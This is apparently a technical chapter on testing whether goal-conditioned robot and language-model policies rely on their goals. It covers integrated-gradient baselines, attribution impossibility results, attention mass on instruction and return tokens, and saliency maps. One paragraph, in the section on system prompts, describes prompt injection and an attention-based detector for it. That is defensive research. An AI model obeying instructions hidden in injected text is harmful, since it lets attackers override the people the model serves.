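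To measure a goal's effect, it is usually better to hold the state fixed. The goal's share of the total is then always 100% and therefore uninformative, but the size of the total is informative because it is in the units of the action. An informative share also requires a reference state, such as a black image. A robot policy has probably never had to act on a black image, so its output there is hard to interpret.

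### Which reference goal to use

The same policy can produce very different totals. In this table the $\tanh$ policy is at position 0, its actual goal is at 1, and only the goal moves:

| Reference goal | Position relative to the agent | Action at the reference | Goal's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector, measuring from the agent's position | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Zero vector, measuring from a corner 2 m to the left | −2 | −1 | 2 |
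| Average of two goals, at −1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Another valid goal, on the left | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Another valid goal, on the right | 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

The usual default is a vector of zeros, but when the goal is a target position, zeros specify an actual position that depends on the choice of origin. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) give a medical example in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. A blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, so it is a poor stand-in for "no measurement". Worse, a patient whose level really was zero would get no attribution for it, because $x_i - x'_i$ would be zero. Transformers that take a desired return as input have the same problem. In a game with only positive rewards, a desired return of zero means scoring nothing, and that input would get no attribution even if it determined every action.

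For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend replacing every word's embedding with zeros. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so a zero vector represents a word with no importance, although they admit that it matches no valid input. They used this reference on a network that classifies questions by the type of answer needed. Sensible phrases such as "how many" received credit for numerical answers, but the attributions also showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. Their argument about short vectors comes from experience with text networks of 2017 and may not hold for the much larger language models inside VLAs.

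An empty instruction is a natural reference for testing whether giving the robot any instruction matters. However, it has fewer tokens than the actual instruction, so integrated gradients has no straight path to follow between them. Researchers therefore pad it to the same length. Language models normally process padding with a mask that hides it from attention, so unmasked padding may be unlike anything in their training data. This reference works better for a policy that was sometimes trained with its instruction blanked out. Even then, the comparison mixes the effect of the instruction's meaning with the effect of having any text at all, which can be large, as the earlier tests with random sentences showed.

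For most questions about goal use, the most useful reference is another valid goal. If the reference for "put the bowl on the stove" is "put the bowl on the plate", the attribution concerns why the robot heads for the stove instead of the plate. Both instructions can come from the training data, though the points between their embeddings still match no real words. Only "stove" gets credit at the input, because the other words are the same in both instructions. "Bowl" gets zero even if changing it would send the arm to a different object. Sturmfels and colleagues show the same problem in images, where a black reference gives black pixels no credit even if they make up the object in question.

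The total attribution is near zero when the reference goal requires the same action as the actual goal. Both of those instructions begin with picking up the bowl, so a policy that follows instructions perfectly will make nearly the same first movements under either, as in the last row of the table. The individual attributions may still be large, with positive and negative ones cancelling. A total near zero is therefore weak evidence that a policy ignores its goal unless the reference requires a different action in the current state.

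An average goal describes how this goal differs from a typical one. The average of several target positions may be a place where no one has ever sent the robot, and the average of several goal images is a blur. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a way round this called expected gradients, which computes attributions against many references drawn from a distribution and averages the results. Every reference can then be a real goal, and the total becomes

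$$F(s, g) - \mathbb{E}_{g'}\big[F(s, g')\big].$$

Averaging over references can hide the goal's effect, though. If the actual target is at the agent's own position, the $\tanh$ policy's action is 0. References on the left and right then give totals of $+1$ and $-1$, which average to zero although the goal determines the action. Reporting the separate totals as well is safer.

### Signed and absolute sums

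A token's embedding has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, each with its own attribution. The usual first step is to add these up, keeping their signs, to get one score per token. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, do this to find which tokens push a model towards a preferred answer $y_{\text{pos}}$ or a worse one $y_{\text{neg}}$. Their output is

$$F(x) = \log P(y_{\text{pos}} \mid x) - \log P(y_{\text{neg}} \mid x).$$

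A robotics researcher could set $y_{\text{pos}}$ to the action that the instruction calls for and $y_{\text{neg}}$ to the action for another instruction. Tokens with positive scores would then favour the requested action. To check the signs, Nguyen and colleagues removed the tokens with the most extreme scores from questions in a truthfulness test. Removing the most negative tokens made two language models favour the preferred answer much more, and removing the most positive ones had the opposite effect. This supports using the scores to pick out influential tokens, but it does not test whether a token with twice the score has twice the effect.

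The next step is to combine the scores of the instruction's tokens, and the result depends heavily on whether their signs are kept. Suppose "put" scores $+0.1$, "bowl" $-0.5$ and "stove" $+0.6$, the other words score zero, and the image scores $+0.3$. The signed sum for the instruction is 0.2 out of a total of 0.5, or 40%. Adding absolute values gives 1.2 out of 1.5, or 80%. The signed sum keeps the link to the change in output, but it can give absurd shares, such as 200% for the instruction if the image scored $-0.1$ instead.

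Shares computed from absolute values always fall between 0 and 100%, but they depend on how finely the input is divided. If 250 image tokens score $+0.01$ and another 250 score $-0.01$, they add 0 to the signed sum but 5 to the absolute sum, so small errors in many image tokens can outweigh a short instruction. A word also counts for more in the absolute sum if the tokenizer splits it into two pieces with opposite signs than if it keeps the word as one token.

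Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) applied this procedure to text and images in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*. They asked vision-language models to rate how concrete a word is and gave them an image that should not affect the answer. For one word, "nature", they computed integrated gradients for the logit of the number that Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, chose. They did this at the first transformer block of the model's language part. The reference kept the chat template but replaced the user's text with padding and the image with a black one. They used eight steps for the sum, then added the signed scores within each token, took absolute values and totalled these separately for text and image.

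| Image shown with "nature" | Rating (1 to 5) | Image's share of absolute attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 3 | 0.2% |
| Random noise | 3 | 4.5% |
| Photograph from ImageNet | 5 | 7.8% |
| Photograph from Wikimedia | 5 | 9.9% |

People had given the word an average rating of 2.92. Jiang and colleagues interpret the rising image share as a sign that the model relied more on the photographs, and offer it as an illustration alongside their larger tests. The example also shows that an input with a small share of the attribution can still change the output. The question was the same each time, so the photographs alone moved the answer from 3 to 5, yet their share stayed below 10%. A robot's instruction could likewise have a 10% share and still determine which object the arm goes to.

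The shares in the table are also hard to compare because the first two explain the logit for "3" and the last two explain the logit for "5". Text and image both move from their references, so integrated gradients splits any interaction between them, as in the product example. Eight steps may be too few, so a researcher who repeats the procedure on a robot policy should report how closely the attributions add up to the change in output.

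### What an attribution can't tell about nearby goals

A user may be tempted to read a high score as a sign that the action would change if the goal moved a little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that integrated gradients cannot support this inference in general. Three policies with a one-dimensional goal show why. The actual goal is 1, the reference is 0, and the output is $F(g)$:

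- The first policy rises from 0 to 1 by the time $g = 0.8$ and is flat from there on. Its attribution is $F(1) - F(0) = 1$, but moving the goal slightly has no effect.
- The second stays at 0 until $g = 0.8$ and then climbs steeply to 1. Its attribution is also 1, and the output is very sensitive near the actual goal.
- The third falls from 1 to 0 by $g = 0.8$ and then climbs in the same way as the second. Its attribution is 0, although it is just as sensitive.

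The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, the attribution to an input depends only on that input's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP both meet these conditions. SHAP averages the effect of adding an input over many combinations of the other inputs.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, there must be a range of possible values around the actual input, and the reference must at least sometimes fall outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear, with two pieces, outside it. Networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, meet this second condition at modest sizes.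 The proof treats inputs as continuous, but Bilodeau and colleagues state that it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values.

Now suppose the user wants to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart, such as "flat" and "sensitive", using only the attribution. Specificity is the worst-case probability of getting the first kind right, and sensitivity is the same for the second. Under the two assumptions,

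$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which a user could match by tossing a coin. The proof constructs, for any local behaviour and any attribution value, a model that has both. It does this by changing the model far from the actual input, as the third policy does near $g = 0$.

The result concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks. A second proof shows how often they fail for the simple functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. At $x = 1$, for a suitable choice of reference, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether attributions could show, for changes within 10% of an input's range, if raising the input would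 raise the output and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. These were small networks for classification and prediction, so the experiments don't show how often the problem arises in robot policies.

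The theorem does not invalidate the comparison with the reference goal. If only the goal changes, its total attribution still exactly equals the difference between the actions under the two goals. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes.

For larger changes, they recommend running the model on many inputs. Suppose the output can change at a rate of at most $L$, and the user wants to know whether it moves by $\varepsilon$ or more anywhere within a distance $\delta$. A bump of height $\varepsilon$ must be at least $2\varepsilon/L$ wide, so random trials will eventually hit it. After $n$ trials the chance of detection is at least

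$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

with no false alarms. For one goal coordinate with $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five trials give a 92% chance. The cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together, and their example with ten inputs needs about 20,000 trials for just over 90%. A short list of goals is much cheaper to check. In LIBERO's Goal suite, for instance, ten runs per state cover all ten instructions.

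Correlated inputs cause a separate problem. According to *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), scores for single inputs can fail even on very simple functions if the inputs include one correlated group, and scoring whole groups can help. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of correlated inputs can be both faithful and stable. In robot data, a policy can often infer the instruction from the scene, so two equally successful policies can rely on the image and the instruction to different degrees. The words within an instruction are also correlated, which is a reason to report a signed total for the whole instruction before comparing its words.

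### Checking attributions by editing a game-playing agent

An early test of integrated gradients in a trained agent ran into correlated inputs too. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied an agent for CoinRun, a platform game in which the player dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. They explained the agent's value estimate, which is roughly its predicted chance of finishing the level. The attributions went to the activations $A(x)$ of a hidden layer, with zero activation as the reference and ten steps:

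$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\,d\alpha\right) \odot A(x),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two arrays element by element and $F$ is the part of the network after that layer. They then grouped the layer's channels into a few directions that tended to earn credit together. Some of these matched objects in the game, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

The signs mostly made sense, with positive scores for coins and negative ones for enemies. But in one frame the buzzsaw direction had a positive score right next to a negative one. Hilton and colleagues suspect correlations between features cause this. If a coin and a long wall always appear together at the end of a level, a network can add 2% to its estimate by assigning 1% to each, or 3% to the coin and $-1\%$ to the wall.

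To test the attributions, they edited the network's weights so that the next layer could no longer read a chosen direction $v$. The edit multiplies the incoming activations by $I - vv^\top/\lVert v\rVert^2$, which removes the part that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what ended the failed attempts:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
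|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and hardly affected other failures. The second edit was nearly as specific, though it also increased collisions with right-moving enemies, possibly because enemies can turn around. These results are good evidence that the directions were important for avoiding those objects. They don't confirm the sizes of the attributions, because the attributions were for the value estimate and the failures depended on the agent's actions.

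The last row shows how much the attributions missed. When buzzsaws were invisible, the original agent hit a buzzsaw in 32.20% of levels, so the edit produced only about 39% of the increase that complete blindness to them would have caused. Repeating the edit raised this to about 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered. The researchers conclude that the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that their analysis had not found.

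The CoinRun agent has no separate goal input, because training fixed its task in the weights, and all of these attributions are for objects it observed. A similar test for a goal-conditioned policy would remove the hidden direction that carries the goal according to the attributions, then check whether changing the goal still changes the actions.

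## Attention weights on goal tokens

A transformer computes attention weights every time it chooses an action, so reading them takes almost no extra computation. Gradients require a backward pass, and integrated gradients require many. However, attention weights describe only one part of the network's computation, so they can make the goal look more or less important than it is. For example, a robot policy may put most of its attention weight on the image and little on the instruction, yet still depend on the instruction.

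In an attention layer, each position $i$ has a query vector $q_i$, and each position $j$ has a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The layer computes all three from the current activations with learned matrices. The weight that position $i$ places on position $j$, and the resulting output, are

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{l} e^{q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j,$$

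where $d$ is the number of dimensions in a key. The weights for each query are positive and sum to one. A layer has several heads, which do this in parallel with different matrices.

### Adding up the weight

The measurer should first choose as queries the positions from which the network produces the action, which are easy to get wrong. A model like OpenVLA predicts each token from the position before it, so the query for the first action token is the last position in the prompt. Decision Transformer predicts the action from the current state token.

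The next choice is which tokens count as the goal. A prompt usually wraps the instruction in fixed text, such as a question about what the robot should do, and this text is the same for every task. With $A$ for the set of queries and $G$ for the set of goal tokens, the attention mass of one head is

$$M = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A}\sum_{j \in G}\alpha_{ij}.$$

In *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply this formula to robot policies with 32 layers. They average the result over each layer's heads and over many samples to get one number per layer.

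The attention mass on an instruction is hard to interpret without a baseline, because instructions are short. With 12 instruction tokens and 512 image tokens, uniform attention would place $12/524$, or 2.3%, of the weight on the instruction. An attention mass of 10% is therefore more than four times the uniform share, although the image still receives 90% of the weight.

Averaging over heads can hide a head that specialises in the goal. If one head out of 32 puts 64% of its weight on the instruction and the others put none there, the average is 2%, which is slightly below an even spread. Also reporting the highest weight that any single head puts on the instruction avoids this, but a search over hundreds of heads will find some high values by chance. Choosing the head on one set of episodes and reporting its weight on another is safer.

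Leaving tokens out also changes the result. Huang and colleagues drop the markers at the beginning and end of the sequence and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. Suppose the opening marker receives 80% of the weight, the image 15% and the instruction 5%. Without the marker, the instruction's share rises from 5% to 25%, although the network is the same.

### What the weight leaves out

The layer multiplies each weight by a value vector, and these vectors differ in length. A weight of 0.05 on a value vector of length 20 contributes a vector of length 1, while a weight of 0.95 on a value vector of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length only 0.475. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measured the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone (*Attention is Not Only a Weight*, 2020). They found that separator tokens in the language model BERT contributed little despite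 receiving large weights, because their value vectors were short.

Tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their content are often called attention sinks. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful. Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that language models put much of their attention weight on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens were. Counting a sink among the goal tokens makes the goal's attention mass too high. If the sink is elsewhere, it takes weight away from both the goal and the image.

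The length of the weighted vector is still not a measure of dependence on the goal. The word "put" may have a large weight and a long value vector, but if every instruction begins with "put", its contribution hardly varies with the task. What matters is how the output changes when the goal changes. For a small change in the goal tokens, with the query held fixed,

$$dz_i = \sum_{j \in G}\alpha_{ij}\,dv_j + \sum_j v_j\,d\alpha_{ij}.$$

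The attention mass adds up the coefficients in the first sum. It omits the second sum, which covers the goal's effect on the attention weights. In deeper layers, the query may also contain information about the goal. Suppose an action token puts 5% of its weight on the instruction and 95% on the image patch showing the object the instruction names, either the stove or the plate. The instruction's attention mass is 5% in both cases, but the instruction determines which patch gets the other 95%.

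As in π0.5, image tokens may also have taken in part of the instruction in earlier layers. Suppose the image tokens put 30% of their weight on the instruction in one layer, and the action token puts 2% of its weight on the instruction and 98% on the image in the next. If the instruction tokens attend only to each other, the instruction's share through both layers is $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.30$, or 31%. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) extends this calculation to the whole network by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. Each matrix is first averaged with the identity matrix to account for the part of each token's content that bypasses attention. This method, attention rollout, corrects for some of the mixing but still ignores the value vectors.

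In the autoregressive policy that Huang and colleagues study, the image comes first, then the text, then the actions, and each token can attend only to earlier ones. Information can therefore pass from the image tokens to the instruction tokens but not back, so attention to an instruction token may also bring in information from the image. Where all tokens can attend to each other, information mixes in both directions.

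### The dispute over attention as explanation

A well-known dispute about attention began with text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied mostly recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and then apply one attention layer to the results. They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient and the change in output when the word is removed. For the recurrent networks, the ranking of words by attention weight generally agreed only weakly with the rankings from the other two measures.

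They then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights among the words often hardly changed the prediction. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while leaving the prediction almost the same, and often found very different ones. They argued that if several sets of weights lead to the same prediction, the original set cannot be "the" explanation of it.

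One reason to expect this result is that a recurrent network mixes information from the surrounding words into each word's vector. In the extreme case where two positions have identical value vectors, changing how the attention weight is divided between them doesn't change the output. The same could happen in a robot policy whose image tokens already contain information from the instruction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, whereas a real network has to compute its weights from the input. For a fairer test, they trained whole new networks to match the original's predictions with different attention. For each text, the training objective was to minimise

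$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_{\text{new}}, \hat{y}_{\text{orig}}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \alpha_{\text{orig}}),$$

where the first term is the difference between the predictions, the second is the divergence between the weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. How far the weights could diverge without harming the predictions varied between datasets.

They also gave the weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word without its context. It performed better with the original weights than with uniform weights or weights from the networks trained to differ, so the original weights contained information about which words mattered. Before these tests, they had retrained the networks with the weights fixed to be uniform. Accuracy barely fell on some datasets, and they argued that such tasks cannot be used to settle the dispute because attention contributes little to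 performance on them.

Much of the disagreement is about whether an explanation must be unique. Jain and Wallace wanted it to be the only one consistent with the prediction, while Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that several could be valid. For a goal-conditioned policy, uniqueness matters less than whether a different goal would lead to a different action. Neither pair tested this, because their networks had no goal input, but their experiments suggest a useful preliminary check. If making a head's attention weights uniform leaves the robot's actions unchanged, the pattern of those weights can't be important for its behaviour.

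### Return tokens in Decision Transformer

Decision Transformer's input alternates between desired returns, states and actions, so the goal makes up about a third of the tokens. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) examined a model trained to control a simulated four-legged robot. They averaged the first layer's attention weights from the current state token over episodes. Most of the weight was on state tokens and very little was on returns.

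The same policy followed its target returns poorly. The desired return falls by the amount of each reward received, so it should reach zero at the end of the episode. In tests by Tanaka and colleagues, it ended far below zero for every target, so the robot collected much more reward than requested. They suggest that the low attention to returns caused this. Because the weights sum to one, a large weight on states leaves little for returns, and information about the target is nearly lost.

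Their redesign removes the returns from the main sequence and brings them back by two routes. One is an extra attention layer in which states and actions can attend only to returns. The attention mass on returns in this layer is always 100%, so it is no longer informative. The other route has no attention weights. It uses the return at each step, $\hat{R}_j$, to scale and shift the state token (and likewise the action token):

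$$s_j^{\text{new}} = \big(1 + \gamma(\hat{R}_j)\big) \odot \mathrm{LayerNorm}(s_j) + \beta(\hat{R}_j),$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are small learned networks and LayerNorm standardises the token's activations.

They measured the average gap between target and actual return on a scale where the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100. For the four-legged robot, the gap fell from 23.2 to 3.5. It also fell on the other 11 robot datasets and on four Atari games, although on one dataset it only went from 36.9 to 36.3. They then tested each route separately on four robots, with Decision Transformer's error set to 1:

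| Version | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attention to returns only | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Scaling and shifting only | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The route without attention did better on all four robots than the route that forces attention onto returns. The redesign therefore shows that a more direct path from the return to the action improves tracking. But the extra layers changed much more than the attention weights, so the result does not show that low attention caused the original failure. A closer test would keep the original network and change only its attention weights on the returns.

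Two studies from 2026 make the low-attention explanation less convincing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, point out that most return tokens are redundant. The difference between two successive desired returns is the reward received in between, so the older tokens add only information about past rewards. Under the usual assumption that past observations and actions contain everything relevant about the state, only the latest return matters. If attention were spread evenly over the 59 tokens in a 20-step window, the latest return would get 1.7%. A policy could put almost no weight on the other 19 returns and still follow its target perfectly.

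Wang and colleagues removed all the returns from the transformer's input and used the latest one to scale and shift the final activations before the action. This leaves no return tokens to attend to, but the action can still depend on the return. The average score over nine robot datasets rose from 75.0 to 82.6, with an improvement on every dataset. When they kept the original design and only hid the older returns, the average rose by just 0.4. However, these scores measure how well a policy maximizes reward, and a policy could score well without being able to hit a lower target return.

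Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, did measure tracking. They changed the training objective by adding a penalty that applies when raising the desired return leads the policy to an action with a lower estimated value. They also added a small convolution, which combines each token's queries, keys and values with those of the tokens just before it, and then tested the penalty without it. These are the tracking errors (root mean square, in points of normalised score) averaged over three robots for each type of recording:

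| Version | Medium-replay | Medium | Medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 20.3 | 25.3 | 18.5 |
| Return-Aligned Decision Transformer | 23.6 | 19.6 | 12.0 |
| New penalty, standard architecture | 13.4 | 14.2 | 10.7 |
| New penalty and convolution | 11.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 |

With the standard architecture, the new penalty reduced the error by about 34% to 44%. The architecture was therefore capable of much better tracking, but the original training objective didn't encourage it enough. The penalty may also have raised the attention on return tokens, so low attention could still partly explain the original error.

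The second row also raises doubts about how general the 2024 redesign's benefit is. The redesign's average error on the medium-replay recordings is worse than Decision Transformer's because of one robot, HalfCheetah, where Yang and Zhang measured an error of 50.2 against 30.9. Tanaka and colleagues had reported 1.8 against 7.2 on the same recordings. The two teams used different error measures, and Tanaka and colleagues tested only target returns that were common in the recordings, whereas Yang and Zhang tested the benchmark's full range. The redesign may have learned to follow only familiar targets.

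### Instruction attention in robot policies

Huang and colleagues used attention mass to study how an instruction's level of detail affects how much a policy relies on it. Their benchmark has 20 household tasks in a simple grid world, each with instructions that range from fine single steps ("if you are holding the rag but it is not yet soaked, soak it") to coarse, broad commands. Policies trained and tested on medium instructions did worse than those given fine or coarse ones.

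They propose that coarse instructions are easy to guess from the image, so a policy trained on them learns to rely on what it sees. To check the first part, they trained a vision-language model to predict the instruction from the image. Its cross-entropy loss was 0.078 for fine instructions, 0.063 for medium and 0.047 for coarse, so the coarse ones were indeed the most predictable. If the second part is right, attention should move from language to the image between medium and coarse instructions. They counted the layers where this happened in three types of policy, which generate actions one token at a time (autoregressive), all at once (parallel) or by gradual refinement (diffusion):

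| Policy | Layers with less attention to language | Layers with more attention to the image |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 4 of 32 | 21 of 32 |
| Parallel | 9 of 32 | 5 of 32 |
| Diffusion | 23 of 32 | 24 of 32 |

Only the diffusion policy fits the prediction. Huang and colleagues say the autoregressive policy shows a similar but weaker pattern, because attention to the image rose in 21 layers (p = 0.11). But attention to language fell in only four layers, which contradicts their account. Their test could detect only a fall in attention to language, and a test for a rise would have given a p-value of about 0.00001. Attention to the image and to language can both rise because action tokens also attend to earlier action tokens. For the parallel policy, Huang and colleagues suggest that mixing between image and text tokens obscures any trend.

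These p-values are all unreliable because the test assumes the 32 layers are independent, when each layer works on the previous layer's output and all of them come from the same trained network. Counting layers also treats a tiny change the same as a large one.

Removing the instruction gave clearer evidence. Success rates fell by 36.3 percentage points for policies trained on fine instructions and by 20.0 points for those trained on coarse ones. This supports the claim that coarse training reduces reliance on language. The reliance remains considerable, though, since the policies trained on coarse instructions lost most of their successes, dropping from about 33% to 12.8%. Some of that loss may have occurred because an empty instruction was unfamiliar.

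Sun, Xia and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference in attention in *What Makes an Efficient VLA?*, a study of how to design a VLA's action head, the module that produces its actions. They compared two heads with the same architecture of four transformer layers. One started training from random weights, and the other from a copy of the last four layers of the policy's language model, Qwen2.5-3B. They ran each for 64 episodes. The attention mass on the instruction in the head's first layer averaged 0.055 with the random start and 0.233 with the copied layers, and the two sets of per-episode values did not overlap.

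The module with copied layers also succeeded more often on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes and instructions, at 79.8% against 72.7%. It is natural to connect the two results, but the breakdown by type of change gives little support for this:

| Change to the task | Random start | Copied layers |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | 86.9% | 87.5% |
| Camera position | 53.0% | 68.3% |
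| Object layout | 62.5% | 84.8% |
| Sensor noise | 41.8% | 66.1% |
| Lighting | 74.0% | 97.4% |

Attention to the instruction was four times as high, but success barely improved on tests that changed the instruction, while it improved a lot on tests that changed the scene. The language result is imprecise because each module had perhaps 140 trials. As with LIBERO-PRO's rewording test, equal scores here don't show that the modules use language equally. Still, the extra success seems to have come mainly from better handling of the images.

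Sun and colleagues also describe an episode in which the instruction was to put a black bowl in a drawer. The text tokens with the most weight in the copied module were "put" and "assistant", a chat-template word that marks whose turn it is. They suggest that "assistant" may be an attention sink or may simply mark the end of the prompt. When they ranked the instruction words across all episodes, excluding template words, nouns such as "stove" and "rack" ranked highest. This is more encouraging, but a weight on "stove" still doesn't establish that the robot would go elsewhere if the word changed. They call their attention evidence correlational and do not claim that it explains the higher success rate.

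A policy can also attend to words whose meaning it doesn't use. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested instructions about how to perform a task, such as "grasp the carrot by its green end". They collected failed episodes from five VLAs in simulation and had another model write a correction for each failure. They reran each episode from the same starting point with the correction added to the instruction, with the opposite advice added instead, or with no correction and a new random seed.

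They also measured how much attention the correction received relative to the original task instruction, at the component that passes language to the actions:

| Model | Attention ratio | Success with correction | Success with inverted correction | Success with plain retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangForce | 1.03 | 6.0% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| π0 | 0.91 | 17.3% | 11.3% | 36.1% |
| QwenGR00T | 0.72 | 8.5% | 7.0% | 22.5% |
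| InternVLA-M1 | 0.70 | 13.0% | 18.3% | 26.1% |
| InstructVLA | 0.41 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 11.9% |

LangForce attended to the correction as much as to the task itself, yet a plain retry worked better than the correction for all five models. No model did significantly better with correct advice than with inverted advice. Park and colleagues conclude that the failure is not simply due to a lack of attention. However, with only 84 to 210 failed episodes per model, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit from attention. LangForce and π0, which had the highest attention ratios, also had the largest differences in the expected direction, at about 5 and 6 points.

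Their next experiment suggests that the cause lies in the training data. Robot recordings usually have one instruction for the whole episode, so the data rarely includes words that describe a particular movement. Park and colleagues added such descriptions to each segment of about 44,000 recorded episodes and retrained the five models. They then checked whether the robot moved further in the stated direction under a correction than under its inverse. With the retrained models, it did in about 84% of episodes, compared with about 53% for the original models and for controls retrained without the descriptions, and 50% expected by chance. Task success did not consistently improve, so the models had learned to respond to directions without necessarily using them to complete the task.

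### System prompts in long dialogues

Language-model agents often receive their goal in a system prompt, a text at the start of the conversation that sets the model's role or rules. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li and colleagues (2024) had pairs of chatbots talk to each other and tested at intervals whether they still followed their system prompts. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted noticeably from their prompts within eight rounds. In the open models, whose weights they could inspect, attention to the system prompt also declined over the conversation.

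Some decline is inevitable as the conversation grows. If attention were spread evenly, a 100-token system prompt would get 20% of it in a 500-token conversation and 2.5% in a 4,000-token one. A fall from 20% to 5% over the same span would therefore mean that each system token had gone from an average weight to twice the average. A decay curve needs this even share plotted next to it, or a comparison with an unimportant text of the same length at the start of the conversation.

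Li and colleagues went beyond the correlation by changing the weights. Their method, split-softmax, takes the total weight $\pi$ on the system prompt and raises it to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. It then scales down the weights on all other tokens so that the sum remains one. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%. This made the chatbots follow their system prompts more consistently, although stronger settings reduced their performance on a general knowledge test. The result shows that attention to the system prompt can affect behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the natural decline in attention caused the drift, since extra weight could help even if the drift had another cause.

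Later work has used attention to instructions both as a warning signal and as a control. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung and colleagues (2025) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a new instruction in text that the model processes. They found that in certain heads, the last token's attention moves from the original instruction to the injected one. They identify these heads using a small set of examples and flag an attack when the heads' average weight on the original instruction is low. The detector needs only a reliable correlation, so it can work even if the weights don't help cause the model to obey the attacker.

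The method in *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) lets users mark the most important parts of a prompt, then adjusts the share of attention on that text while the model generates its answer. Venkateswaran and Contractor report that models followed instructions better as a result. As with split-softmax, the evidence that attention matters comes from changing the weights and observing the model's behavior.

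## Saliency maps of what the agent observes

A policy that follows the instruction "pick up the bowl" should respond to the pixels that show the bowl. Researchers can check this with a saliency map, an image that shows how much each part of the observation affects the agent's output. They check whether the map highlights the named object, and whether the highlight moves to a different object when only the instruction changes. This tests goal use only indirectly, because the map measures the effect of the observation and not the effect of the goal.

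A single saliency map is weak evidence that a policy uses its goal. Suppose that in every recording from one kitchen, the operator picks up the bowl. A goal-blind policy trained on those recordings still has to find the bowl, so its map will highlight the bowl too. The goal-blind policy that Lian and colleagues trained succeeded in 99.6% of trials on LIBERO's Object suite, and its saliency map would probably have looked sensible.

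### What a moving map can establish

A goal-blind policy produces the same saliency map for every goal if the state, any random noise and the output being explained stay the same. If the maps for two goals differ under these conditions, the goal must affect the network's computation. The output has to stay the same because explaining the logit for "left" under one instruction and the logit for "right" under the other will produce different maps even for a goal-blind policy.

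A map that stays put proves much less. If the map is the derivative of an output $y$ with respect to the state $s$, a small change $\delta$ in the goal changes it by

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial s}(s, g+\delta) - \frac{\partial y}{\partial s}(s, g) \approx \frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial s\,\partial g}\,\delta.$$

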